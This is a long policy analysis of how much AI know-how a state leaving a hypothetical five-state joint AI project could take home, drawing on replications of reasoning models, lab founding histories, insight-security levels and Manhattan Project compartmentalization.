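AI agents may be starting to contribute research ideas too. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that they still criticised the agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

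*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgment among the things agents currently lack. This is compatible with Opus 5.5's success in TasteVal, where someone else had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers.

### Taste in a model's weights

If AI systems can exercise research taste, some of a project's judgment may remain when its staff leave. The five states could train a model on their own research records and use it to choose experiments. That judgment would be in the model's weights, and a state that left without a copy would immediately lose access to it, though it could still train its own model on any answers it had saved.

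Losing access to frontier agents could matter a great deal. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access.

Researchers who relied on such a model might also develop less research taste to take home, because they would have had less practice in choosing. Something similar happened in the American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing stopped, when younger designers began to believe whatever their computer programs produced. The remaining members would have the same weakness, which would be a serious problem if their model developed a blind spot that nobody on the staff could recognise.

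Anyone can buy access to the judgment in publicly sold models, including the departing state. Suppose the state used Opus 5.5 to choose its experiments, and the model's advantage in TasteVal carried over to frontier research. With a tenth of the project's computing power, the state would make as much progress as experts with 23 per cent of it. But the remaining members could buy the same model and restore their tenfold advantage, so the state would progress faster than it would without the model but would not catch up with the project.

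The cost of using agents is unlikely to stop a government. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, at list prices. For twenty people working 250 days a year, that is $12 million a year. A bigger risk is that the company selling the model could cut the state off, either by its own choice or because the company's government ordered it to. The state would then have to rely again on the judgment of the people who came home.

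A public model would lack information about which 50 ideas the project had tried without success, but the returning researchers could supply it. As public models get better at choosing experiments, that information may become more valuable than the researchers' own taste, because the state can't buy it from anyone else.

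## What outsiders and former employees have rebuilt in AI

A departing state can't buy the project's unpublished results, but other laboratories may discover the same things and publish them. AI companies have been catching up with one another for years. Some had only a rival's announcement to work from, while others had a published paper or had hired people from the leading company. Their progress roughly shows how much each of these helps, although the companies also differed in money, chips and talent.

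### Four months from o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that writes out its steps in a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 would place among the top 500 American students on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics Olympiad. It attributed this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training data. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that OpenAI also hid the model's reasoning from users. Outsiders knew roughly what the approach was and that it worked, much as other governments knew after 1945 that an atomic bomb was possible.

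DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that the model solved 79.8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, slightly more than the December version of o1. It did worse than o1 on a test of short factual questions, scoring about 30 per cent to o1's more than 40.

DeepSeek probably did not do all the work in those four months. It already had V3, a base model with 671 billion weights that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its researchers had also published the main algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), before OpenAI announced o1. GRPO compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If r is the score of one answer, its advantage A over the group is:

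A = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r

If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Trained this way without worked examples, a preliminary model called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on AIME.

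OpenAI's announcement may still have saved DeepSeek time. Guo and colleagues say that none of the other approaches researchers had tried, such as grading each step of the reasoning or searching through many possible solutions, had matched o1's general reasoning. A laboratory that knew OpenAI had succeeded with reinforcement learning could use more of its chips for that method. But DeepSeek might have made the same choice without the announcement.

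Alibaba's Qwen team was also working on the problem. It first released its reasoning model QwQ in November 2024, according to *APPO* (2026), two months after o1. QwQ was not as good as R1. Even a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers beat QwQ, which had 32 billion, on AIME. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, and QwQ and R1 support that view.

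### Learning from R1's answers

DeepSeek gave those trying to reproduce R1 much more information than OpenAI had given DeepSeek. It released R1's weights, six smaller models and a paper describing the training in stages, but withheld the training data and many of the settings. Unlike o1, R1 showed its reasoning, so anyone could distil that as well as its answers.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the attempts to reproduce R1. Many teams distilled R1 by training an existing open model on its correct solutions to maths and coding problems. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, started Open R1, one of the most ambitious projects. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes its three planned stages: distilling R1, repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then combining both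 in the full training process.

The table compares some of the distilled models with DeepSeek's own. The scores are percentages of the 2024 AIME problems solved.

| Project | Training examples | Model with 32 billion weights | Model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 | – |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 | 31.3 |
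| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3 | 20.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | – |
| Open R1 | 220,000 | – | 36.7 |
| Synthetic-1 | 894,000 | – | 30.0 |

Two projects using models with 32 billion weights matched DeepSeek within about a hundred days. LIMO reached most of DeepSeek's performance with 817 carefully chosen examples, which suggests that the model it started from already had much of the ability. The projects using 7 billion weights did far worse than DeepSeek, even one that had more examples. They did not all start from the same version of the underlying model, so the gap may not be due to the data alone.

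Small differences in these scores mean little. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested one 14-billion-weight model repeatedly on the 2024 exam, and the number of problems it solved ranged from 17 to 24.

No project in the survey's comparisons rebuilt R1 at full size; the largest model had 72 billion weights, about a ninth as many. Most projects also trained only on maths, code and similar problems, whereas DeepSeek had added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks. Open R1 seems to have stalled. In spring 2026 Hugging Face's *Open R1* still described the project as a work in progress, but Ecosyste.ms' *Open R1* showed that nobody had updated the code for seven months.

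### What the paper on R1 left out

Repeating the reinforcement learning was harder than copying the answers. The best-documented attempt is *DAPO* (2025), which the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University published on 17 March, eight weeks after R1. They started from the same open 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had used for a smaller experiment and applied GRPO as published. Their model scored 30 on AIME, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's.

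They then found several problems that the paper on R1 had not explained. One follows from the formula for A. If all 16 answers to a question are right, they all get the same score, so A is zero for each and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves, so the team discarded such questions and drew new ones until the batch was full. This last change raised the model's score from 42 to 50.

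Another problem was the limit on how far each update can raise a token's probability, usually 20 per cent. Under that limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas one with a probability of 0.9 is hardly restricted, since no probability can exceed 1. Unlikely tokens therefore stayed unlikely, and the model's answers became almost identical. Raising the limit to 28 per cent helped keep the answers varied. The team also changed how it penalized overlong answers, and gave every token equal weight so that long answers counted for more.

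The finished system beat DeepSeek's 47 points in half as many training steps. It was still a much smaller model than R1, and the team had worked only on mathematics.

A later version of the R1 paper credits DeepSeek researcher Zhibin Gou with proposing a large clipping limit to improve GRPO. That sounds very similar to the change ByteDance and Tsinghua had to find for themselves. If so, anyone who had worked with Gou could have explained it to them in a minute. The 17-point gap in the first attempt gives some idea of how much such details mattered, though an able team closed it within eight weeks.

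Other teams were less successful. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models made by applying more reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several mathematics tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Of the models tested, only DeepScaleR, trained on 40,000 maths problems, did clearly better across the benchmarks. Researchers could thus read the same papers, start from the same free model and still get little from the method.

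### The people who left OpenAI

Anthropic's founders brought more knowledge from OpenAI than its published GPT-3 paper contained. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020, seven months after the paper came out, and set up Anthropic the following month. *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* (Thompson, 2023) lists seven founders, five of whom co-authored the GPT-3 paper, including its lead author, Tom Brown. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela had been its vice-president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted at least nine other OpenAI employees besides the siblings, while Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) counted around 12.

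The group had experience with most of the work needed to build a language model. Anthropic (2021) mentioned its members' earlier research on GPT-3, on scaling laws (formulas that predict how models improve with size and data) and on learning from human preferences. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and later another $580 million, which it intended to use for large-scale experimental infrastructure. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so Anthropic had less money than its rival, but the gap was much smaller than tenfold.

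Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in August 2022, about 19 months after its founding. It did not release Claude until March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was stronger. By October 2026 Anthropic had the leading model, but it had spent more than five years hiring people, raising money and doing its own research.

It is hard to tell how much time the inside knowledge of Anthropic's founders saved. Meta's engineers, who had not worked on GPT-3, published OPT-175B in 2022, so both companies had a large language model roughly two years after the GPT-3 paper. The models were not equivalent, because Anthropic had trained Claude to be a helpful assistant, while Meta had only pretrained OPT-175B. Meta was also much richer, which may have made up for some of what its engineers had to learn.

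### Mistral's three founders and Meta's eleven recruits

In April 2023 three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had worked on the Llama language models. They raised €105 million within two months and released a model with 7 billion weights that September. It outperformed a Llama model nearly twice its size, but it was too small to match GPT-4.

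Mistral's founders had first-hand experience at two leading laboratories, but three and a half years later their company was still some way behind the frontier. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls its new Mistral Large 4 a strong model but says that Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose weights anyone can download, is smarter. Muse Spark Open trails the best open Chinese models.

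Meta had plenty of chips and a large AI laboratory, but it had fallen behind too. In the summer of 2025 it recruited 11 researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Jackson (2025), in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*, reports that seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a hardware company. OpenAI's chief executive said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to Fortune's *Key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's memo on Meta's new superintelligence AI effort* (2025). Meta also invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, as part of a deal to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help run the division.

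Its first family of models, Muse Spark, did not reach the frontier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an improved version in July 2026. The larger Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, about 15 months after the recruits arrived. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it "brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Lambert broadly agrees, putting it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

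Meta trained Muse Wonder in Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) puts Meta's planned US spending at over $600 billion in three years. The recruits may have shown Meta how to use its computing power better, but the company was also adding more.

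### Who moves and who stays

Leading researchers often change companies more than once. Luke Metz left OpenAI to co-found Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Each move spreads know-how further, and it becomes hard to tell which company's ideas a researcher is using.

Movement between the United States and China has been less even. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China. Chinese researchers already established in the United States have tended to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers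 working there in 2019 and found that nearly nine in ten were still in the country in 2025.

DeepSeek therefore did not need a team of returning employees from OpenAI or Google to build R1. The minority with American experience could have taught their colleagues, but affiliation with an American university does not give someone access to a company's unpublished training methods. China could also draw on its own universities and on companies with years of AI experience. A smaller state that left a joint project would probably have fewer people with AI experience for its returning researchers to work with.

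The later version of DeepSeek's R1 paper marks five contributors who no longer worked with the team, none of them among the 18 core contributors. Keeping its core contributors may have helped DeepSeek retain its unwritten knowledge while competitors studied its published work.

### Why the newcomers caught up

| Builders | What they started with | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, for R1 | o1's announcement, its own algorithm and base model | About 4 months after o1 | Level with o1 in maths, behind in factual knowledge |
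| ByteDance and Tsinghua | The R1 paper and an open model | 8 weeks after R1 | Beat DeepSeek's experiment at the same size, not the full R1 |
| Open R1 | The R1 paper, weights and answers | Unfinished after more than a year | An early small model well behind DeepSeek's |
| Anthropic | 11 to 14 people from OpenAI | About 19 months after founding | Behind GPT-4 on release |
| Mistral | Three founders from Meta and Google DeepMind | About 5 months after founding | A good small model, far from the frontier |
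| Meta | 11 recruits, an existing laboratory and enormous computing power | About 15 months after hiring | Behind only Claude Opus 5.5 |

These times aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek and ByteDance already had staff, software and chips when they read about their competitor's success, while Anthropic and Mistral had to set up companies. What counted as a competitive model also changed between 2022 and 2026, because methods that were once the best keep losing value.

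Publication and independent discovery probably explain most of why reasoning models spread so quickly. The basic idea was simple, several groups had been working towards it, and OpenAI had revealed which method succeeded. DeepSeek's paper then let many more people try it.

Distillation accounts for much of what the smaller R1 projects achieved, since they trained on R1's answers. It explains R1 itself less convincingly, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. Guo and colleagues say that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not include such answers on purpose. Even if these answers helped, DeepSeek had to get the reinforcement learning to work.

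The strongest evidence that people carry know-how between companies comes from Meta. It had money, chips and a large staff before July 2025, yet it caught up only after hiring people from its competitors. But Meta also changed its leadership, access to training data and scale of computing at about the same time, so no one can isolate the effect of the 11 recruits. The recruits were also exceptionally able, and some might have done as well without seeing a competitor's secrets.

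Mistral's experience suggests that inside knowledge is not enough without computing power. Its founders knew how two leading laboratories worked but could spend far less than Meta. Mistral also chose to release small, efficient models, so its early results partly reflect its business strategy. It is still the closest of these cases to a national team with good people and limited means.

These are also unusually successful examples. Investors and employers picked people with strong records, and companies that never produced a notable model attract little attention. The average researcher that a government called home would probably achieve less than the average founder of Anthropic.

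### Twenty people with a tenth of the chips

Twenty people leaving the five-state project would be enough to begin. That is more than Anthropic started with and nearly twice the number Meta recruited. But Anthropic's founders included people who had led much of the work, whereas the twenty might include nobody senior. The team would be better off with four people from each compartment than with twenty specialists in a single stage.

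Money would be a bigger problem than it was for Anthropic. If the cost of developing a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year, as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, it would grow about 525-fold in five years. The equivalent of Anthropic's first $124 million would then be about $65 billion, well above the Centre's estimate for the first three years of its whole project. This calculation is crude, but it shows why a small group of people with the right experience could get closer to the frontier in 2021 than a similar group could in 2026.

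DeepSeek is a more encouraging precedent, since it too trained with about a tenth of its leading rivals' computing power. But it had far more than twenty researchers and had spent heavily on hardware. The twenty would have to hire many more people, and a state with few experienced AI engineers would find that difficult.

Their best option might be to skip pretraining. They could download an open model such as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, or one of the stronger Chinese models, and improve it with what they remembered about post-training. The four people from the project's post-training group could start almost immediately, while the four from pretraining would have less to do at first because someone else would already have completed the most expensive run. The state would have to check the licence, because Meta's places conditions on commercial use and covers the model's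 outputs.

A team that took this route could gain a lot from small unpublished details. ByteDance and Tsinghua had to find several corrections before their version of GRPO worked as well as DeepSeek's. Engineers who remembered similar corrections from the project could apply them in their first experiment. They would have to act quickly, because a competitor might publish the same corrections within a few months.

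If the twenty chose to train their own model from scratch, they would probably need one to two years to produce a good one, judging by Anthropic and Meta. By then, many of the specific methods they had brought home would be public or out of date. Their experience of choosing experiments and getting a large training run to work would stay useful longer, but with a tenth of the project's computing power, they would still be unlikely to match its newest model.

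## What compartments can stop a national team from learning

The more of the project's unpublished methods the twenty researchers see, the more they could use at home. The project can keep people from learning methods outside their own compartment with locked offices, separate servers and rules about who may discuss what. These measures can't make anyone forget a method they have already learned, so the project has to put them in place before a member state gives notice that it is leaving.

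Compartments imposed later would still limit what a team could take home. If the founding agreement required a year's notice of withdrawal, and the project shut the departing team out on the first day of that year, the team's newest inside knowledge would be a year old when it went home. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the team's methods would then need about three times as much computing power as the project's, unless it had caught up from publications. But a government that expected this treatment would keep its plans to leave secret until its people had learned what it wanted.

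### Dr. Chen's question

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five "insight security levels" for AI developers. Each level adds measures to the one below and is meant to stop a stronger adversary. Level 1 should stop an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, while level 5 should have a plausible chance against a state that spends up to $1 billion and assigns 1,000 experts for years. Protection against insiders, such as disgruntled employees, begins at level 3.

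They illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. One team has a training recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen is on another team, which chooses the training data. To decide which data to prioritize, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What separates her from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | Nothing |
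| 1 | The whole recipe, from a secure internal site | Nothing, once she has logged in |
| 2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | Managers' judgment |
| 3 | A summary that leaves out the techniques and settings | Formal compartments, with records of every transfer |
| 4 | A similar summary, marked so that the company can trace a leak | Separate encryption keys and approval by two people |
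| 5 | A similar summary, on a storage device that two people hand over | Separate buildings, networks and staff |

At level 2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. Only custom stops a friendly colleague from telling her more. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged information. At level 4, her computer also tracks any document she writes using the summary and restricts where she can send it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment, and the office that passes on her request has no access to technical content.

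Dr. Chen learns much the same thing at every level from 2 upwards. If her state left the project, she would take home the summary but not the recipe. The higher levels mainly make it harder for a spy or hacker to get the rest. Most of the protection against colleagues who follow the rules therefore comes from levels 2 and 3, which disrupt research much less than levels 4 and 5. The stricter levels would matter more if a government told its staff to collect everything they could before leaving.

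### Twenty experts and a problem with level 5

The levels are based on expert judgment rather than on trials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts rated how feasible each type of attack was and how well each set of measures would work. Four had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging how to keep secrets than how much the measures would harm research.

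The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalization. They also thought that even the least capable adversaries could exploit former employees. But they disagreed sharply about measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would have drawbacks. They differed on whether the benefits would outweigh those drawbacks in a particular organisation.

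Level 5 is especially hard to apply to a joint AI project. It allows only people cleared under a single national system to access the most sensitive insights, and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. A joint project has no single national system, and most of its staff are foreigners to any one member.

The member countries could recognise each other's clearances or set up a common vetting office, but vetting is meant to identify people who might secretly help another government, and a departing team would return to its own government openly. Level 4 already requires staff with the most sensitive access to disclose relationships that could create conflicts of interest. In a joint project, every researcher has such a relationship with their own country.

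Alternatively, each state could staff one compartment with its own cleared nationals, which would satisfy the level 5 rule within each compartment. But a state that left would take its compartment's whole staff with it, and the remaining members might have nobody who understood that part of the work.

### How many people a state needs to cover every compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that level 5 makes spying far harder, because an adversary has to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each one separately. A member state doesn't have to do either, because the other members have already let its people in, and those people can pool what they know once they are home. How much they know together depends on how many compartments they cover.

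Assume that the project assigns each of a state's n researchers to one of five compartments at random. Each compartment is equally likely, and one researcher's assignment doesn't affect another's. Assume also that they never change compartments, learn nothing about the other four, and all go home. The probability that the state has at least one person from every compartment is:

P = 1 − 5 × 0.8ⁿ + 10 × 0.6ⁿ − 10 × 0.4ⁿ + 5 × 0.2ⁿ

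Each researcher misses a given compartment with probability 0.8, so all n miss it with probability 0.8ⁿ. The formula subtracts 0.8ⁿ for each of the five compartments. A team can miss several compartments, so the remaining terms correct for counting those cases more than once.

The last column of the table requires at least two people from each compartment, because one person may have done only a narrow job or forgotten a lot.

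| Researchers from one state | At least one from every compartment | At least two from every compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.5% | Impossible |
| 10 | 52% | 1% |
| 20 | 94% | 67% |
| 30 | 99% | 95% |

Six colleagues would cover 3.7 of the five compartments on average and would probably miss at least one. The twenty researchers from the five-state project would almost certainly cover all five, though only part of each.

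Real assignments are not random. A state with a strong tradition in chip design might have most of its people in infrastructure and none in post-training. But a state that insisted on a place in every compartment would need only five people.

Moving staff between compartments also makes compartmentalization less effective. If each of the twenty had worked in two different compartments, the probability that they would include at least two people from every compartment would rise from 67 to more than 99 per cent. Level 4 calls for people in highly privileged jobs to rotate, so that their replacements might notice misconduct. A joint project could get this benefit and keep its compartments separate by rotating people only within their own compartment.

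Smaller compartments would help too. With twenty equal compartments, twenty randomly assigned people would cover about 13 on average and have almost no chance of covering all twenty. But going from five compartments to twenty would raise the number of pairs that might need to exchange information from 10 to 190.

### Limiting each nationality to two compartments

The project could also let each state's nationals work in only two of the five compartments. The probability that a state's twenty people cover all five would then fall from 94 per cent to zero. With about ten people in each of its two compartments, the state would know those two better and the other three hardly at all. At least three states would have to pool their teams to cover all five.

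The Manhattan Project is a precedent. General Groves allowed some French scientists to join but kept them in a compartment in Canada, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. He did not want people to spread bomb-making knowledge around the world after the war. He was also concerned about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in the British delegation who had refused to take British or American nationality. He accepted Rotblat only after James Chadwick intervened and after interviewing Rotblat himself.

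These compartments seem to have protected the subjects they covered, since the French went home without knowledge of weapons design and the British with little knowledge of plutonium metallurgy. But both countries eventually tested a bomb, so the compartments at most delayed them.

Such a rule would cause political problems in a joint AI project. Each state would help pay for the whole project but see only two-fifths of it. Several states would want their people in pretraining, and one that got only data and infrastructure might reasonably ask to pay less. The rule would also make it harder to form the mixed teams that the Centre for Future Generations recommends, and a state that felt shut out would have more reason to leave.

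A departure could also hurt the remaining members more. If five states each supplied 200 people and split them equally between two of five compartments, with two states in each compartment, a state that left would take half the staff of both its compartments.

### Groves, Oppenheimer and the weekly colloquium

Groves wanted compartments throughout the Manhattan Project, regardless of people's nationality. Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) quotes Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, in which he wrote that each member was to know his own part in the total effort, "that, and nothing more". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites.

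Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to accept a more open arrangement at Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, scientists there could read any document that would help them work more effectively. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that people were discussing too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists to the colloquium but not technicians.

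Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago laboratory and the Tennessee plants, even though Los Alamos needed this information. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls at the boundary of Los Alamos in return for the freedom inside, including fences, guards, censorship of private letters and limits on travel.

Boundary controls do little to stop a departing team from taking what it has learned, because the team has worked inside the boundary for years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, also worked inside the boundary. Narrower compartments might have reduced what they could pass on, but both would still have known about their own work on the bomb.

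Los Alamos produced a working bomb in a little over two years, but it is hard to say whether Groves or Oppenheimer was right because nobody ran a similar laboratory under stricter rules for comparison. Compartments did not prevent carelessness. The project carried out more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Investigators usually attributed the leaks they uncovered to carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

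Even Groves made exceptions when security would have slowed the work. In July 1943 he cleared Oppenheimer because he considered him "absolutely essential", although a security officer suspected that Oppenheimer might still have Communist connections. A joint AI project that urgently needed a particular expert would probably overlook her nationality too.

### What secrecy costs

Research on wartime patents is better evidence of how secrecy affects later invention. The US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications secret during the Second World War and lifted most of the orders in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compared how often later patents cited these inventions.

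Among inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, longer secrecy was associated with fewer citations. After allowing for differences between fields and years, Gross found that secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. People could still build on the inventions once the secrecy ended, but they had lost several years in which they could have done so.

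Gross also found that the secrecy worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only when the orders ended.

Gross found no detectable effect on citations for contractors in the wartime research programme. The contractors may have heard about each other's inventions through the programme, though the citations cannot confirm this. If that explains the result, it supports Oppenheimer's approach of sharing secrets inside the project while keeping them from outsiders. Strict compartments would put colleagues in the same position as inventors outside the programme.

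Compartments also take staff time. Suppose each of the 200 people in the data group asks one question like Dr. Chen's every month, and writing and checking an answer takes two working days. The answers would take 400 working days a month, the full-time work of about twenty people. At level 5, each answer would need two researchers to write it, a security officer to review it and two people to hand it over.

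Compartments could do even more harm when nobody thinks to ask the right question. *Security Classification of Information* points out that decision makers can go wrong when need-to-know rules keep relevant facts from them. In a compartmentalized AI project, the data group might spend months improving a type of text that the post-training group had already found useless. The pretraining group might lower the learning rate to fix a problem that faulty chips had caused.

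### The people who have to see across the walls

Some people need information from several compartments to do their jobs. Whoever plans a large training run needs to know how much good data there is, how big a model the chips can handle and which settings suit both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each person to at most one top compartment is particularly difficult in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas.

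These integrators are likely to take more knowledge home than anyone else. The liaison officer in the five-state project also saw reports from every compartment, but she had never trained a model. An integrator has to understand the results well enough to act on them, and she holds much of the project's transactional knowledge. An integrator could tell her government how to organise a new laboratory as well as which methods to try.

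Stricter compartments make integrators more important, because other staff know less about the whole project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew about all of the Manhattan Project. He was an American general in an American-led project, so there was little danger that he would take his knowledge to another country. In a joint project, every integrator has a home country to take that knowledge to, and most members will want at least one integrator of their own.

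Suppose the five-state project has ten integrators, two from each state. Even if the other 18 people in the departing team had worked in only two compartments, the team's two integrators would know a good deal about all five compartments. A limit on nationalities would therefore achieve little unless it covered integrators too.

The project could choose integrators only from the states that seemed least likely to leave, but the other members would then have no one involved in the main technical decisions. It could instead split the integrator's job between two people, one coordinating data and pretraining and the other post-training and infrastructure. Each would know less, but somebody would still have to settle disagreements between them. Under either arrangement, the project could also impose confidentiality duties that continue after a state withdraws, though these would be hard to enforce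 if a government wanted to use the knowledge.

### Assistants that can read everything

An AI assistant can weaken compartments without anyone intending it. Companies often give coding assistants access to all their code so the assistants can find relevant examples and suggest changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant may include restricted methods in its answers to people without permission to see them. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern.

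How easily a project can keep an AI assistant from revealing one compartment's information to another depends on how the assistant got that information. If it searches files when someone asks a question, the project can limit each search to files that person may open. If the project has trained the assistant on those files, the information is in its weights, where file permissions no longer apply. It is safer to train a separate assistant for each compartment on only that compartment's records.

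Separate assistants would be less useful because each would know about only part of the project. Level 4 also bars people who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to outside companies. The project would then have to use its own models or others it could install on its own machines. This could be a serious disadvantage if the best models were available only through an outside company.

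An assistant with access to every compartment could also do some of the integrators' work, comparing results across compartments and telling the data group only what it needed to know. Fewer people would then need to see the whole project, and a member state cannot call an assistant home as it can a person. But the assistant would have to be very reliable at withholding information, and a state that obtained a copy of its weights might get knowledge from every compartment at once.

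### What walls can do for each kind of know-how

Compartments protect model weights best, because the project can withhold the weights from every national team without hiding anything the teams need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an organisation can protect its weights at level 4 while keeping its insights at level 2. This combination might suit a joint project, which could guard the weights closely without making its researchers work under military conditions. It would not stop a state that hosts the servers from keeping the weights.

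Compartments can limit how much of the source code's design each engineer understands. The post-training group can use the pretraining group's software without reading its code, if its members know the inputs and outputs. If the 50,000 lines of code were divided equally among the five groups, each engineer would need to read only about 10,000 of them. The infrastructure group would need wider access, because it has to find out why other groups' programs crash. A departing team with people in every group could still piece together most of the design.

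Data recipes are easier to compartmentalize because one group can give another a finished dataset without the recipe. The pretraining group can train on text without knowing how the data group filtered it or which prompts produced the synthetic part. The data group can also be divided, since the people who filter web pages don't need to know how others create reinforcement learning tasks. The person who sets the overall mixture needs to know more, and so does anyone investigating whether bad data caused a loss spike. Compartments can keep most of the recipe from most of the staff, but a state with people in each part of the data group could recover the recipe's main features.

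Hyperparameter lore is much harder to divide within the group that uses it. The settings depend on one another, so an engineer who knew only one could not do the job. The project can keep the lore from the 800 people outside the pretraining group, but to keep it from a particular state, the project would have to exclude that state's engineers from the group from the beginning. It might decide that excluding them is not worth a political quarrel, because other laboratories may soon publish many of the same rules.

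Compartments can only reduce people's chances to learn research taste, for instance by keeping junior researchers out of discussions about which experiments to run. They are better at hiding the results of failed experiments. In the earlier example of 100 ideas, 5 of them good, a researcher who knew about all 50 failures could expect one success from ten random choices. If she knew only about the 10 failures in her own compartment, she could expect 10 × 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.56, hardly better than the 0.5 she would get with no inside knowledge. Twenty colleagues from all five compartments could reconstruct the full list at home. The researchers who stayed in their compartments would each know about only a fifth of the failures, and might waste time repeating the others.
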